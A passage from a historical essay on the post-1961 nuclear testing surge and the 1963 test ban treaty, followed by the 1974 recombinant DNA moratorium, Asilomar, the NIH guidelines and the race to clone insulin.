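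The Tsar Bomba was part of a backlog only in a loose sense. The moratorium had not held back the earlier superbomb, which the Soviet government had shelved for its own reasons more than a year before the moratorium began. Khrushchev's order for the 1961 bomb was new and political, and the designers could fill it quickly because they had a spare casing, a proven principle and a scheme they had sketched during the halt. This is closer to an overhang, because the knowledge and parts were available but unused until he asked for the bomb.

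The Tsar Bomba added very little militarily. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area it devastates grows with the two-thirds power. A 100-megaton bomb therefore devastates only about 4.6 times the area of a 10-megaton bomb, though it weighs roughly ten times as much. Ten of the smaller bombs would destroy more than twice the area for about the same weight. The Tsar Bomba was also so bulky that it hung partly outside the plane that carried it, and the Soviet Union never deployed it.

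American officials said publicly that they had considered such weapons years before and found no essential use for them, but in private they were less certain. The Defense Department thought very large bombs would be significantly better at destroying deep bunkers. In March 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for the most powerful bomb that could be built without further nuclear tests and carried by a B-52, but the United States never built one.

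Sakharov had worried since the 1950s about the harm testing did to people. At his insistence, the designers replaced the uranium in the bomb's final stage with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. Yet he had calculated in 1958 that even "clean" explosions would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton over the following 8,000 years, because they produce radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. By that estimate, the 50-megaton test alone would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

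The less spectacular tests that autumn achieved more. Time reported that a panel led by Hans Bethe had studied the Soviet series and found that the Soviet Union could now get far more explosive power from a given weight, which opened the way to much more powerful missile warheads. The panel also concluded that Soviet designers had developed better fission triggers for hydrogen bombs than the Americans had, and had worked on missile defense. The article is secondhand and appeared while Kennedy was preparing to justify new American tests, so it may exaggerate the Soviet lead. But American designers had also wanted further testing so they could build better missile warheads.

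### Backlog, political signal or last chance?

A backlog would explain why the Soviet series was so large and varied from the start. In October 1961, for example, a submarine off Novaya Zemlya fired a nuclear torpedo in the weapon's final test before it entered service. The navy had first tested an earlier nuclear torpedo there in 1955. The small American devices that were ready in September 1961 fit the same pattern, as does the first American test in which a missile carried a live warhead to its target, held in the Pacific in 1962. The military had been waiting years for some of these results.

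However, a backlog shrinks as people work through it, and Soviet testing grew in 1962. Some of the 79 tests that year could still have been delayed work, since a program's busiest months need not be its first. But by then the laboratories had also had time to learn from the 1961 explosions and design new devices. Some of the American tests were new work too, including three of Ripple, a Livermore design that promised very high yields from relatively light weapons.

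Political signalling explains the date of the restart and the size of the largest bombs. Khrushchev announced the 50-megaton test in advance at the Communist Party congress, and joked that a full 100 megatons might break the Soviet Union's own windows. Cameramen filmed the preparations for a documentary to impress foreign visitors. Most of the autumn's tests were far less impressive. The 24 atmospheric tests on Novaya Zemlya released nearly all of the 86 megatons, and the other 35 Soviet tests in 1961 released about 0.2 megatons between them. These small explosions weren't needed to frighten Washington and make more sense as weapons development.

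There is also some evidence that testers hurried before an expected ban. Norris and Cochran attribute the high American totals of 1962 and early 1963 to the prospect of a halt to testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. That is plausible for the Pacific series, which accounted for more than a third of the 1962 tests, but less plausible for the Nevada tests, most of which were underground, where such a halt would not have applied. Testers might have hurried these too if they feared a complete ban, which diplomats were still trying to negotiate.

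The evidence that the Soviet Union hurried to test before a treaty comes mainly from Sakharov. He hoped that an "absolute record" would let the designers get everything they needed from one series, so that it would be the last. But Sakharov did not decide when the Soviet Union would stop, and he was despondent when high-yield testing continued for another year. Khrushchev did not act as if he expected a treaty soon. In late 1961 his negotiators withdrew their earlier acceptance of a few inspections, and until the late spring of 1963 he rejected any agreement that left out underground tests.

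Rivalry seems to account for much of what happened after the first autumn. The Bethe panel's findings helped push Kennedy toward testing in the atmosphere, and the Soviet explosions revived American interest in very large bombs. Soviet leaders presumably watched the Pacific series with similar concern, though there is less evidence of what they thought. Soviet testing was also growing before the halt, from 6 tests in 1955 to 34 in 1958, and might have kept growing without it.

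The surge most likely had several causes, and their mix changed over time. Khrushchev ended the halt for political reasons, and much of the first series was delayed weapons work. In 1962 each side was also responding to the other, and the Americans may have been hurrying to finish in the Pacific. Soviet planning documents could show how much of the 1961 program the designers had ready before July. Without them, any precise division of the surge among these causes is guesswork.

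### The 1963 treaty moved testing underground

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere on November 4, 1962, and the Soviet Union on December 25. Neither had yet agreed to stop. The Cuban missile crisis that October had made both governments more interested in a treaty, but they still could not agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban would require. Khrushchev offered two or three. The Americans had come down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

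The hardest question had always been how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and a ban that left out underground tests avoided it. The United States had suggested such a ban several times since 1959. In June 1963 Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War in a speech that Khrushchev admired, and the following month American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, and it took effect on October 10. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. France and China did not join, and both later tested in the atmosphere.

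The treaty therefore gave legal force to a stop that had already begun, and it greatly reduced fallout. But it did little to slow weapons development. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success and also say that it made underground testing routine. By the end of 1992 the United States had carried out 836 underground tests, including joint tests with Britain, about 720 after the treaty. The Soviet Union, which conducted no tests in 1963, resumed with nine in 1964 and continued testing until 1990.

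Moving tests underground did limit the size of explosions. A 50-megaton fireball has a radius of about three miles, and no mine could contain that. The largest Soviet underground test, in 1973, released about 4.2 megatons. According to Norris and Cochran, all Soviet tests after 1963 released a combined 38 megatons, about a sixth of the Soviet total for 1961 and 1962 alone. The treaty therefore ruled out developing very large bombs, the one kind of development that required atmospheric tests. McNamara told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons, despite his request that March.

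Kennedy needed the Senate's consent to the treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, would probably have defeated it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing energetically in every environment. They eventually supported the treaty on conditions that included further nuclear testing and better national capabilities for detecting violations.

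The United States also committed to staying ready to test in the atmosphere, so that another Soviet resumption would not catch it unprepared as the last one had. American planners hoped this readiness would deter the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty. They prepared experiments that were hard to do underground, such as studies of the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, which can damage electronics. The Atomic Energy Commission aimed to be able to test a 50-to-100-megaton bomb within 90 days of a presidential order.

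Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed standard bomb casings that could carry experimental warheads. One was as large as a B-52 could hold, and another was so large that it would have hung partly outside the plane, like the Tsar Bomba. In June 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, asked whether the country needed such a bomb ready within 90 days. Someone wrote on his memo, "My guess is we could go slower on this." The preparations went ahead anyway, and crews trained with the giant casings for about a decade, though the Soviet Union never broke the treaty.

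## How early was the recombinant DNA moratorium, and what ended it?

Unlike the nuclear powers, the biologists who put off some recombinant DNA experiments in July 1974 acted before the work had hurt anyone. But their worry had begun three years earlier, with a graduate student's thesis project.

Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford in December 1970. Berg studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals, and he suggested that Mertz try putting its genes into *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral DNA as they multiplied, giving the laboratory plenty to study. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and bacteria carrying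 a tumor virus's genes might spread cancer. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop.

Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature*. They proposed that scientists ask whether such an experiment "needs to be done", and not do it if it was dangerous and unnecessary. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), Pollack and Sambrook never sent the letter because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate.

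Mertz dropped the project. Berg at first saw no real danger in it, but he discussed the hazards widely that summer, including with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European debate. In October 1971 David Jackson, a researcher in Berg's laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube. That winter Berg decided that nobody in the laboratory would put the new molecule into living cells. The National Library of Medicine writes that Berg had never planned to put it into bacteria deliberately, but in Yi's reconstruction, that was the purpose of Mertz's project.

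Berg's private halt applied only to his own laboratory, and others soon went further. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme *Eco*RI cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to each other. Anyone could now join two pieces of DNA by cutting both with *Eco*RI, mixing them and sealing the joints with a second enzyme. By June Mertz was making SV40 hybrids very efficiently. When someone asked her at a meeting that August whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them.

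Stanley Cohen, in another Stanford department, and Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, applied the method to plasmids that contained no viral DNA. In March 1973 they showed that their joined plasmids multiplied inside *E. coli*. By October, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they had done the same with DNA from a toad. Berg learned of the toad experiment only afterward and was upset because his group had lost its priority. Yi thinks the suspension of the tumor-virus work gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

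### From a conference vote to a public letter

Boyer announced the plasmid result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. A majority of those present voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences that they were worried. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned the Academy in a letter that some of the new hybrid molecules were potentially hazardous to laboratory workers and the public (Singer and Söll, 1973). They asked the Academy to set up a committee but did not ask anyone to stop work.

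Biologists disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. At a meeting on tumor viruses that January at the Asilomar conference center in California, Berg had compared carelessness to playing "Russian roulette" with other people's health. Francis Black of Yale replied, in effect, that cancer research might be worth five or ten deaths. Berg then had the staff of his own laboratory, which worked with SV40, tested for antibodies to the virus. All of them had the antibodies, so the virus had evidently infected them, though none was ill.

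The Academy put Berg in charge of its committee, which did not meet until April 1974, ten months after the Gordon Conference. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some planned the tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying, "I was really shocked." Because one laboratory's restraint was no longer enough, the committee decided to ask everyone to hold back.

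### What Berg's committee asked scientists to defer

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the committee's letter, appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974, with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and Watson. The committee defined the two types of experiment to defer as follows:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance they do not already carry, or that combine resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature
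- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The committee asked only for careful thought about using DNA from animal cells. Such DNA often contains sequences that also occur in tumor viruses, so a biologist might accidentally clone something dangerous. The committee requested no delay for other work, such as joining harmless bacterial genes. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety organization, that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

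Other sources besides AI Impacts misdescribe the halt. The National Library of Medicine calls it a moratorium on "rDNA research", and Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, writes that leading experimenters suspended "their work with recombinant DNA". Grace writes that scientists delayed three types of experiment, but the letter lists two. Even Yi, in one passage, attributes the call for a pause to the 1975 conference, which ended the pause.

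Some research continued during the halt. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, refer to the "present, more limited conduct of research", a phrase that makes sense only if some research was continuing. Nobody seems to have counted the experiments that went ahead or the ones that scientists put off, so the size of the backlog in February 1975 is unknown.

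### Late for the technique, early for harm

The call for a halt came two years after joining DNA became easy, and thirteen months after Boyer told the field that the joined DNA could multiply in bacteria. By then Cohen's group had already put genes from the bacterium *Staphylococcus* into *E. coli*, where they worked as they had in their original host. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen describes the toad experiment as the next step in the same series.

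Two years after the letter, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental assessment by the US National Institutes of Health, still reported no known case in which the technique had produced a hazardous agent. The halt also came early relative to the experiment that had started the argument, putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. This had been feasible since mid-1972, but the people best placed to do it had chosen not to.

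However, the organizers focused on near-term dangers. Grace examined whether Asilomar was an example of people preparing for a danger fifteen or more years away, as many who worked on AI risk in 2015 thought they were doing, and concluded that it was not. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered discussing long-term benefits but not long-term risks. Most people at the meeting expected the risks to shrink as they learned more, which gave them little reason to plan for distant ones.

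Baltimore also said he knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods. That may be true of the methods, but in November 1969 a Stanford student, Peter Lobban, had proposed joining genes from different species and suggested using bacteria to make human hormones. So a few people could see the technology coming three or four years in advance. Lobban's proposal helped inspire the research but led to no safety rules, which did not come until laboratories were requesting plasmids from each other.

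### Ending the halt by matching experiments to containment

Berg's committee gave two conditions for ending the moratorium in its letter. Near the start, it called for better evaluation of the hazards or adequate protection against them. At the end, it set a looser condition, asking scientists to wait only "until attempts have been made" to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution" of the open questions. The committee also called for an international meeting early the following year, so in practice the halt had a date when people would reconsider it.

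About 150 people came to Asilomar in the last week of February 1975, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They had almost no new evidence about the hazards. Berg and colleagues admitted in the conference statement that evaluating the risks had "proved to be extremely difficult", and that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. Under the stricter version of the exit condition, the moratorium should have continued.

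The participants instead agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to its estimated risk. The physical barriers ranged from a ban on drinking at the bench to airlocks and showers. The biological barriers would be bacteria and plasmids so disabled that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants were encouraged that these looked feasible, and Berg and colleagues expected disabled bacteria to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

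This scheme replaced the single condition for ending the moratorium with many. Biologists could start an experiment once their laboratory had the containment assigned to that experiment, which for the lowest-risk work meant immediately. For riskier work, they had to wait for better laboratories or for bacteria that did not yet exist. Participants agreed that a few experiments should wait whatever the precautions: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

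The participants were less united than the statement suggests. Grace reports that the organizers had planned to issue the recommendations as their own, without a vote, because they did not expect consensus. Participants insisted on voting and backed the document overwhelmingly, but Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against it, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Cohen and Boyer later complained that people had been afraid to speak their minds. On the last evening, a law professor spoke about who would be liable if the research injured someone. The talk frightened many of the scientists and seems to have made them more willing to agree on rules the next day.

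### Why some experiments waited much longer than seven months

The meeting was in February 1975, seven months after the letter. In practice, the halt on some experiments lasted at least three times that long, because there were then only outline rules, few suitable laboratories and no approved disabled bacteria.

The rules took sixteen months. NIH, which funded most of the research, adopted the Asilomar recommendations as a stopgap while its advisory committee wrote detailed guidelines. Many people wrote to criticize the committee's July 1975 draft, mostly for being too lax. That December the members compared three competing drafts and voted on them item by item. NIH's new director, Donald Fredrickson, then insisted on a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson says he later heard that the committee's chairman came back from the telephone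 with drooping shoulders to tell the members.

Fredrickson issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976. He chose not to wait for a formal environmental review, which could have taken years, partly because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". NIH (1976) said in its announcement that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the guidelines did.

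Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains how they worked. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice in microbiology, P2 added some precautions, P3 required a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, and P4 was an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous known germs. Biological containment had three levels, all based on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut:

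- **EK1:** the standard K-12 strain with existing plasmids or bacterial viruses
- **EK2:** a disabled version in which no more than about one in 100 million of the transplanted genes would survive outside the laboratory
- **EK3:** an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people

Each experiment needed a combination of the two. Random fragments of bird DNA, for instance, required P3 and EK2. If a biologist first isolated a single harmless fragment and purified it to 99 percent, either requirement could drop by one level.

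The guidelines also banned six kinds of experiment: using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or cancer viruses; cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin; making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species; releasing any recombinant organism into the environment; spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, if this could make a useful drug less effective; and growing more than ten liters of an organism known to make something harmful. NIH's committee could make exceptions to the last rule.

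| DNA put into *E. coli* | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin genes | Defer | Defer | Forbidden for very potent toxins |
| Animal viruses | Defer | Disabled bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory, with exceptions for some purified segments | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Random fragments from primates | Weigh carefully | Disabled bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
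| Random fragments from other mammals and birds | Weigh carefully | Disabled bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory | P3 with EK2 |
| Random fragments from toads and other cold-blooded vertebrates | Weigh carefully | Safest bacteria available and a low-risk laboratory | P2 with EK2 (EK1 for embryonic tissue) |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | No request to wait, unless Type 1 | Minimal precautions | P1 with EK1 |

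For mammal DNA, the restrictions tightened when the moratorium ended. In 1974 Berg's committee had asked biologists only to think carefully before cloning it. After Asilomar, they were supposed to clone random fragments only in disabled bacteria, which were not yet available. Anyone who followed both sets of recommendations could therefore have cloned random fragments of mammal DNA during the seven-month moratorium but not in the months after it.

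The participants at Asilomar had expected disabled bacteria "in the near future", and in December 1975 specialists at a workshop in California still expected them soon. By January 1977, according to Singer, NIH had certified one disabled strain, for use with either of two plasmids, and one disabled bacterial virus. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so scientists could clone random fragments of primate DNA only in the few P4 laboratories. Much of the animal-virus work that Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer in July 1974 had to wait at least until the guidelines appeared 23 months later, and longer in laboratories without the right facilities.

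British guidelines, also issued in 1976, were broadly similar to the American ones but did not specifically prohibit any experiment. The American rules were binding only on NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), although by early 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and two other federal agencies had applied them to their own grants.

### Was the alarm reasonable?

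The feared epidemics never happened, and NIH began loosening its rules in 1979. Grace writes that people widely agree the research turned out to be fairly safe. Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1974.

The skeptics had a good evolutionary argument. Natural selection has already adapted bacteria to their surroundings, so a foreign gene is more likely to burden them than to help. In an example from NIH's draft assessment, a new strain starts at 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, a little over a week if the bacteria divide every hour, it has fallen to one cell in a million.

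That argument does not work for every gene. NIH pointed out that a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic has a large advantage wherever people use the drug, and resistance had already spread rapidly in nature over the previous twenty years. The spread of resistance was one of the hazards behind the Type 1 deferral. A bacterium can also cause trouble without thriving. Singer notes that K-12 survives passage through the human gut, where it might transfer its plasmids to resident bacteria, although the available evidence suggested that this would be rare with the plasmids in use.

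There was also some reassuring evidence about SV40 itself. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and in the 1950s doctors unknowingly injected it into millions of people. By 1977, Singer writes, there was no sign that it had harmed them. But those people had received the ordinary virus, and Pollack was worried about bacteria that could make its proteins inside the gut, so this evidence only partly addressed his concern.

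Fredrickson's criticism of his own side is more damaging. He thought the molecular biologists should have consulted infectious disease experts, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. If he was right, some of the knowledge needed to calm the alarm already existed in 1975. According to Grace, scientists did not yet know at the time of the conference that genes often move between species in nature, which also makes artificial transfers look less alarming.

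Grace finds no strong evidence that disaster was close, and no strong argument for safety that scientists had overlooked. She tentatively sides with most scientists, who thought the concern was worth acting on. She also notes that a person can favor precautions while believing the danger is probably imaginary, since even a small chance of catastrophe may justify a delay. This is a reasonable defense of the original halt, which covered two types of experiment for seven months, but a weaker defense of the rules that followed, which lasted much longer and covered far more work. With better advice, those rules might have been relaxed sooner. Fredrickson himself thought the guidelines needed revising within six months.

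Because the hazards were not real, we can't tell from this case whether the precautions would have worked against real ones. The disabled bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed. Grace adds that the value of containment depends on what might escape. If dangerous organisms would escape about once a month and better procedures halved that rate, the procedures would prevent half the harm from organisms that cause a brief stomachache. But if a single escape could devastate civilization, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

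The scientists were also judging their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been involved. This bias would have led to too little caution, so it cannot explain why the alarm was, in hindsight, too great. But it casts doubt on how firmly the same people would have acted if the danger had been real and stopping had meant giving up a whole field.

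### Commercial and military uses were left out

Critics also object that the organizers explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. One working group warned of military applications and recommended an international treaty against them, but the conference did not take this up. Peterson suggests that fears of biological warfare were easing by then, because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress toward banning such weapons.

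The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained that participants had assessed mainly the experiments they wanted to do themselves, and so ignored "commercial ventures" and possible misuse. This is slightly unfair, because in the conference statement Berg and colleagues warned that serious problems might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The ten-liter limit addressed part of that concern, but they otherwise left the issue for later, when commercial activity had already begun. Berg knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before the conference.

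Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda. They believed the meeting succeeded because it stuck to questions that scientists could answer, and that the same approach would fail for a moral dispute such as the one over stem cells. They may well be right that a broader meeting would not have agreed on anything in four days. But the narrow agenda also meant that nobody considered the question Pollack had raised in 1971, whether a given experiment needed doing at all. Mertz thought that was for society to decide, and she gave up recombinant DNA work.

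The guidelines did not bind companies, which many people expected to be a problem. Grace found that companies apparently always followed them anyway, having more money for safety than universities and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Yi's example of a breach comes from the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

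## How fast did recombinant DNA research grow once rules replaced the halt?

The number of NIH projects involving "genetic manipulation" nearly tripled between 1978 and 1982, according to *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science.

| Fiscal year | Projects | Increase on the year before | Awards (millions of dollars) |
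|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 546 | – | 61 |
| 1979 | 847 | 55% | 103 |
| 1980 | 1,061 | 25% | 131 |
| 1981 | 1,400 | 32% | 164 |
| 1982 | 1,588 | 13% | 185 |

These counts are rough. NIH staff indexed grant applications and progress reports by key words, and "genetic manipulation" included some projects that did not use recombinant DNA. The dollar figures cover each full award, even if recombinant DNA was a small part of the work. The National Science Foundation, a much smaller funder, also increased its spending. It spent about $35 million on grants with some recombinant DNA component in the six years from 1975 to 1980, then $9.8 million in 1981 and $12.8 million in 1982.

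A bigger problem is that the NIH series starts in October 1977, fifteen months after the guidelines appeared and more than two and a half years after Asilomar. It therefore can't show whether biologists rushed to do delayed experiments when the halt ended. Checking for such a burst would require a yearly count of experiments or publications going back to 1973.

The field also had almost no earlier growth rate to return to. When Berg's committee asked for the halt in July 1974, biologists had been cloning DNA in bacteria for little more than a year, and only a few laboratories had done it. By fiscal 1978, with the strict 1976 guidelines still in force, NIH was funding several hundred projects. The field grew greatly under the rules, but these figures don't show how much faster it would have grown without them.

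### A slow restart, and a second halt in Cambridge

The riskier work did not begin immediately after the guidelines came out in June 1976. Five months later, the National Institutes of Health (1976) was still promising to publish detailed procedures for submitting and reviewing projects.

Many experiments also needed disabled bacteria. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss developed the first such strain, χ1776. His patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, lists a first application on September 27, 1976, and NIH had certified a disabled strain by January 1977. Experiments that required one therefore waited up to two years after Asilomar.

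Meanwhile, in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for its own six-month moratorium on all research at Harvard and MIT that needed P3 or P4, the two highest levels of physical containment. The council also appointed a review board. According to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), its members were a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and reported in January 1977 that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few added restrictions. The council agreed in February.

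The Cambridge halt was closer to a true moratorium than the regime that followed Asilomar. It covered a defined set of experiments, had a time limit, and ended with a decision by people with no stake in the research. It probably delayed research by less than its full length, because experiments that also needed disabled bacteria could not have started much earlier.

Cambridge also provides some evidence that national rules can speed up research. The National Library of Medicine judges that the original moratorium briefly slowed progress and that standard rules then helped research advance. The Cambridge board could recommend an existing code that experts had spent more than a year writing. Without it, the board would have had to write its own rules or prolong the halt. Berkeley, Princeton and several other places later made the NIH guidelines mandatory too, so researchers didn't have to follow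 a different code in every town.

### The rules outlasted the worry behind them

NIH took two and a half years to revise its guidelines, and Fredrickson wrote that they were "practically frozen" in the meantime. He blamed NIH for not including a way to change them. Scientists were particularly irritated that they needed the agency's approval before altering projects already under way.

NIH's advisory committee began revising the rules in January 1977. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Biologists used K-12 in most of their experiments, so their conclusion removed much of the reason for the strict rules. But the revised rules did not take effect until January 2, 1979, eighteen months after the workshop.

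NIH spent most of that time on consultation. It published one draft in September 1977 and held a two-day hearing on it in December. In July 1978 it published another, which ran to 136 pages with supporting documents, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. It then held another hearing and considered 170 written responses. Opponents of the research also went to court. One lawsuit sought to stop all recombinant DNA experiments, and another tried to block a study of the risks, which could have kept the rules strict by preventing researchers from gathering evidence. The government won that case in March 1978. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, but none reached the floor of either house.

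The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also set up a regular procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, NIH would publish it for comment at least 30 days before a committee meeting, and the committee would vote on it in public. By August 1982, Talbot writes, NIH had been amending the guidelines about every three months.

A 1981 Office of Technology Assessment report on genetic engineering described how NIH loosened its rules. In January 1980, NIH stopped requiring institutions to file a formal agreement for each K-12 experiment. These experiments made up about 80 percent of the total. In November 1980, it stopped registering or reviewing experiments whose containment level the guidelines already specified, about 97 percent of those permitted. By then, scientists could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the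 lowest containment levels. Nobody had yet produced a host organism that qualified for the highest level of biological containment. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss, who had worked hard to weaken K-12, came to think experiments with the ordinary strain were harmless and called for looser rules.

### The race to clone insulin

Insulin research is one example of how the rules affected a line of work. Diabetics were injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, and bacteria carrying the human gene might make human insulin in any quantity. The obstacles to this research came from the 1976 guidelines rather than the 1974 letter.

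Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, began with the rat gene. They made DNA copies of the gene's messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. They then had to join the copies to a plasmid that would carry them into disabled bacteria, but NIH had to certify the plasmid first.

In Yi's account, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory, got a plasmid called pBR322 from Herbert Boyer's laboratory and used it from January 16 to March 3, 1977. He believed that pBR322 was approved, but NIH had not yet certified it. The group discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones, and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene. They eventually destroyed the clones.

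NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on April 18. The group used it to clone the gene again and announced this on May 23, without mentioning the earlier attempt. The second cloning took only about three weeks, so people later suspected that the experiment had not been done as the published paper described.

If the paper was accurate, certification delayed work on the rat gene by about two months, from early March, when the group already had clones, to early May. The delay added little safety, because pMB9 was less safe than pBR322, as well as technically inferior. Janet Hopson, a writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory, found that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment knew of only three violations nationwide, none dangerous, but it noted that others might have gone unreported.

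The human gene was harder, because the guidelines called for a P4 laboratory and hardly any existed. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard used one in Britain but, according to Yi, got no further there than rat genes. Boyer looked for a way to avoid working under P4 conditions.

He found one in synthetic DNA. The guidelines were strict about human DNA largely because a fragment taken from human cells might carry an unknown virus or an unwanted gene. A gene that chemists assembled from its basic units would contain only what they put in. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an artificial insulin gene.

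The method suited small proteins because each amino acid requires three units of DNA. Somatostatin, a hormone of 14 amino acids, needs only 42 units plus start and stop signals, while insulin, which has 51 amino acids, needs at least 153. The team made somatostatin first, as a trial, and announced in December 1977 that bacteria had produced it. By September 1978 bacteria were also making human insulin, nineteen months after the project began and four months before NIH relaxed its rules on natural DNA.

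The rules clearly redirected this work. Riggs recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan", and Yi argues that someone else might have won the race without Asilomar. It is less clear whether the rules also delayed the work. In 1977 biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches called introns, which those organisms' cells cut out before using the instructions but bacteria cannot remove. A natural human insulin gene would therefore not have worked in bacteria. The synthetic gene avoided this problem before anyone involved could have planned for it. But copying messenger RNA, as the San Francisco group did with the rat gene, also avoids it, because the cell has already removed the introns from the RNA. With a P3 laboratory and no other restrictions, Goodman's group might have had the human gene just as soon.

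Human insulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, reached the market in 1982, according to *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft proposal for a history of the biotechnology industry. The four years from laboratory to market included clinical trials and building a manufacturing process, and the rules may have slowed the manufacturing work. Companies needed an exception to exceed the ten-liter limit, and another for each further increase in scale. NIH's committee began reviewing companies' applications in September 1979 but had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. Many in the industry found the repeated approvals burdensome. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment thought drug companies could meet the large-scale safety standards fairly easily, because they already took similar measures to keep their products pure.

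### Patents and companies during the halt

The moratorium applied to experiments and did not stop scientists from preparing to make money from the results. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, learned of the toad experiment from a newspaper article in the spring of 1974. He persuaded a hesitant Stanley Cohen to seek a patent, and Cohen submitted a description of the invention on June 24, a month before the letter calling for the moratorium appeared with his name on it.

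Cohen and Boyer's patent traces back to an application filed on November 4, 1974, during the moratorium. Patent law explains the date better than the moratorium does, because American inventors had one year from first publication to apply, and the first paper had come out in November 1973. But the timing looked bad, and in February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers discussed with Stanford biochemists how other scientists would see a university that was seeking a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". Two of Cohen and Boyer's coauthors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, were also unhappy and refused to sign statements that they were not inventors.

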